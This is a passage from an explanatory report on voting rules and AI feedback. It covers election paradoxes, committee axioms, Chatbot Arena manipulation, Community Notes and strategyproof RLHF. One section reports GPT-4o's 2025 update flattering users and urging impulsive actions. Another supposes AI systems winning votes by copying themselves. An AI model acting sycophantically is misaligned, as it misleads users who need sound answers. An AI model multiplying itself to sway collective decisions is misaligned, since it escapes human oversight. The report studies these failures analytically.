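If a rule should elect the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, the fault therefore lies with the rule. Peltola's supporters can answer that she had the most first-place votes, so she would also have won under plurality, while Begich was the first choice of fewer than three voters in ten. Graham-Squire and McCune think either candidate had a reasonable claim to win. They attribute the occurrence of so many paradoxes in one election to a close contest with unusual politics, in which two Republicans split the vote and one of them was highly polarising.

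Nobody appears to have gamed the election. The same three candidates met again in November, with a fourth who got less than 2 per cent. Graham-Squire and McCune report that Palin again finished ahead of Begich, so her supporters had not moved to him in large numbers, even though the August result had shown them that doing so might elect a Republican. Peltola won again, this time as the majority favourite. The higher turnout of a general election probably helped her, and her first weeks in office may have helped too, but two elections are too few to separate these causes. The August ballots also do not show who would have won under another rule, because the parties might have put forward different candidates.

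### Committees and average scores

Elections for councils and committees should also give minorities their share of seats. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) tested rules that elect several winners against 13 axioms. They generated electorates of 50 voters in many ways and counted how often each rule's chosen committee broke each axiom. The table gives some results for elections with seven candidates.

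| Rule | Average over 13 axioms | Condorcet condition | Dummett's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 19.5% | 75.6% | 30.8% |
| Neural network trained on all 13 axioms | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Committee with the fewest violations | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% |

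For committees, the Condorcet condition requires electing the group in which every member beats every outsider by a majority, if such a group exists. Dummett's condition protects minorities. With five seats, for example, if 40 per cent of voters rank the same two candidates above all others, both must be elected. The single transferable vote extends the instant runoff to several seats, and Chamberlin–Courant is designed to give as many voters as possible at least one member they approve of.

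Caiata and colleagues found it striking that rules meant to find individually popular candidates, such as the Borda count, did well even on axioms about proportionality. That result is an average over generated electorates, and the exceptions matter most to a permanent minority. Suppose 100 voters elect five of seven candidates. Forty voters rank b₁ and b₂ in the top two places, half in each order, and rank the other five below in evenly mixed orders. The remaining sixty rank those five on top, again evenly mixed, and b₁ and b₂ at the bottom, half in each order. The Borda count gives each of the five 320 points and each of the b's 250, so the forty get no seats. The single transferable vote elects both b's in the first count, because each has 20 first places and the quota is about 17. If the voters always split this way, the forty never win a seat under the Borda count.

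Some of the differences come from details that no axiom covers. Chamberlin–Courant often produces ties among many committees, which the experimenters broke by the order of the candidates' names. Breaking them instead by how many voters have two approved members, then three, and so on, lowers the average violation rate from 19.5 to 6.1 per cent.

The trained network had the lowest average of any rule tested. On a small collection of real ballots, its rate was 10.2 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for random committees. The real and generated elections also differ in other ways, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but Caiata and colleagues take the result as a sign that the network is sensitive to the electorates it trained on.

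An average also hides how failures overlap. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (Bardier, 2025) gives an example in which a rule meets one axiom 80 per cent of the time, another 40 per cent, and both together 35 per cent. Bardier proposes that whoever chooses a rule should first say how much each combination of axioms is worth, which can't be worked out from the probabilities. Two axioms may matter more together than apart, or may largely repeat each other.

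### A chatbot trained on its users' approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company described what had gone wrong in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. (Sycophancy is its word for telling people what they want to hear, which in this case included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.)

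OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals and has to decide how much each one counts. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often marks a bad answer, but OpenAI believed that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

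OpenAI's update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests evaluated sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The problem was that the training rewarded approving clicks, which record how an answer felt at the time, but a person who asks about stopping a medicine needs an answer that will still look good a month later. As far as anyone knows, people pressed the buttons sincerely, so this wasn't gaming. There is also no sign that the training failed to increase the reward.

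OpenAI could compare users of the new version with a control group using the old one, but this didn't help, because the trial measured approval too. A control group can show that a change caused an outcome, but not that the outcome was worth having. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI presented its explanation of the cause as a belief, not as the result of removing one change at a time.

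### A public leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, see answers from two anonymous models and vote on which is better. The site has collected millions of votes and uses them to rank models by Bradley–Terry score. Developers advertise their places on the leaderboard.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) objected that a few large companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30 per cent. Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of questions visitors ask.

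Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when every vote is honest. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. This inflation, called regressional Goodhart, disappears if the developer has to collect new votes for the chosen version. Singh and colleagues also entered identical copies of one model, and the copies received different scores.

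The operators replied that any developer could ask for private tests, that such tests help companies find out what people prefer, and that the paper contained errors, including a simulation that overstated the benefit of picking the best version. They had a point, because real versions differ in quality. Picking the top scorer therefore selects partly for luck and partly for merit, and no one can tell the proportions from the public scores alone.

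The version of Llama 4 that first ranked near the top of the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the model that Meta released. The released model later ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules to require this.

In these cases the developers gamed the inputs, or at least chose them to their advantage, while the scoring rule followed its formula. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that outsiders could also attack the votes. In an offline copy of the site, an attacker could tell which model had written an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and could then move a model up or down with roughly a thousand votes. The experiment does not show that anyone had done this.

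Visitors to the leaderboard tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, and in 2024 the operators added an adjustment that estimates each model's score with length and formatting held constant. The adjustment helps if formatting is only decorative, but it removes credit for a real merit if a table makes an answer easier to use. Votes can't distinguish the two cases, because a visitor presses the same button in both.

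### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and the public sees a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In the core version that X has documented, the system predicts each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a general average, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, and iₙ is how helpful note n is to people in general. The last term, which captures viewpoint, is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The system fits these numbers to the ratings, with a penalty that makes it explain as much as it can by viewpoint before it raises iₙ. It publishes a note if iₙ reaches about 0.40.

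Suppose a note has iₙ = 0.10 and fₙ = 0.8, and its raters stand at +0.7 and −0.7. Viewpoint adds 0.56 to the predicted rating on one side and subtracts 0.56 on the other. The note stays hidden even if its supporters greatly outnumber its opponents. A note with iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0 appears. The rule deliberately departs from majority voting so that one side can't publish notes by outnumbering the other.

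The drawback is that many disputed questions get no public note. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in July 2025 that more than 90 per cent of about 1.7 million notes written since 2021 had never reached the public. Many of these were presumably poor, late or repetitive, or had too few ratings, so the figure doesn't show how many good notes the rule hid. A smaller study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, is more relevant because its researchers first judged the notes. Of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, 209 displayed none of them. The sample was small, and the group had chosen the topics, which were among the most divisive.

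Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the system in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. The simulated system withheld a substantial share of those notes. A coordinated minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could also suppress notes it targeted. The requirement for agreement makes this easier, because a group that wants to block a note only has to make one side appear to reject it. The public ratings don't establish how often this happens on X, since an organised campaign and sincere dislike can produce the same pattern.

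Agreement between opponents is a proxy for accuracy here. It works well when the two sides make different mistakes and badly when one side rejects a true statement. That failure can happen even when the rule follows its formula and nobody cheats. A defender of the rule could argue that a note half the readers distrust would persuade few of them anyway. Testing that defence would require showing hidden notes to randomly chosen readers and measuring what they believed afterwards.

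### Manipulating the electorate as well as the vote

Strategy-proofness, the condition that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, rules out one kind of manipulation. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists many more that could affect AI systems that would follow a society's combined values. Someone has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each of these decisions can be manipulated.

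| | When designing the system | When the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Include only allies | Kill or exclude rivals |
| How to measure values | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How to combine them | Draw the groups to suit oneself | – |

In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a powerful AI system and instructs it to follow the values of everyone alive. A second country, which has invested in weapons, kills the first country's people so that the system will follow its own values. Every axiom in this report could hold throughout, since axioms such as anonymity and the Pareto condition take the list of voters as given. In a milder version, if AI systems themselves could vote, someone could win without violence by making copies of them.

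Designers can also manipulate a system without breaking any ethical rule. Several ways of measuring and combining values are defensible, so a designer can work out which one gives the result they want and then defend it on principle. Baum argues that designers can't use society's combined values to judge such choices, because the choices determine what the combined values are. He doesn't think all influence is bad, since teaching ethics also changes people's values. So a designer needs a separate standard for telling good influence from bad.

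His evidence comes from human politics, such as gerrymandering, voter suppression and sham elections. He says that few AI systems built on social choice were in use when he wrote, and that those were mainly for research. He therefore identifies what designers should guard against but doesn't estimate how often such failures occur.

Theorists have made more progress on the narrower problem of raters who lie. Suppose five people each state how formal a chatbot should be, on an unlimited scale, and their true wishes are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the average, which is 4, the last person can claim to want 28 and raise the result to the 8 they actually want. The same lie has no effect if the developer uses the median, which is 3. By lying, any of the five could only leave the median unchanged or move it further from their own wish.

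In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to RLHF. They prove that under existing methods a single dishonest rater can do unlimited damage to the group's total welfare. They also prove that, in the worst case with k raters, any fully strategy-proof method achieves only 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their own method estimates a reward model from each rater's answers and combines the estimates cautiously, using medians. It is approximately strategy-proof and approaches the best result as raters and data increase, if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

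The medians ignore how strongly people feel. Even if the person who wants a formality of 8 would be badly harmed by anything less, the median stays at 3, and the developer can't tell a true report of that harm from a lie. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem already implied some sacrifice of this kind for voting. How much of it developers should accept depends on how many raters lie. They can't work that out from a record of the ratings unless they also know what the raters sincerely preferred.
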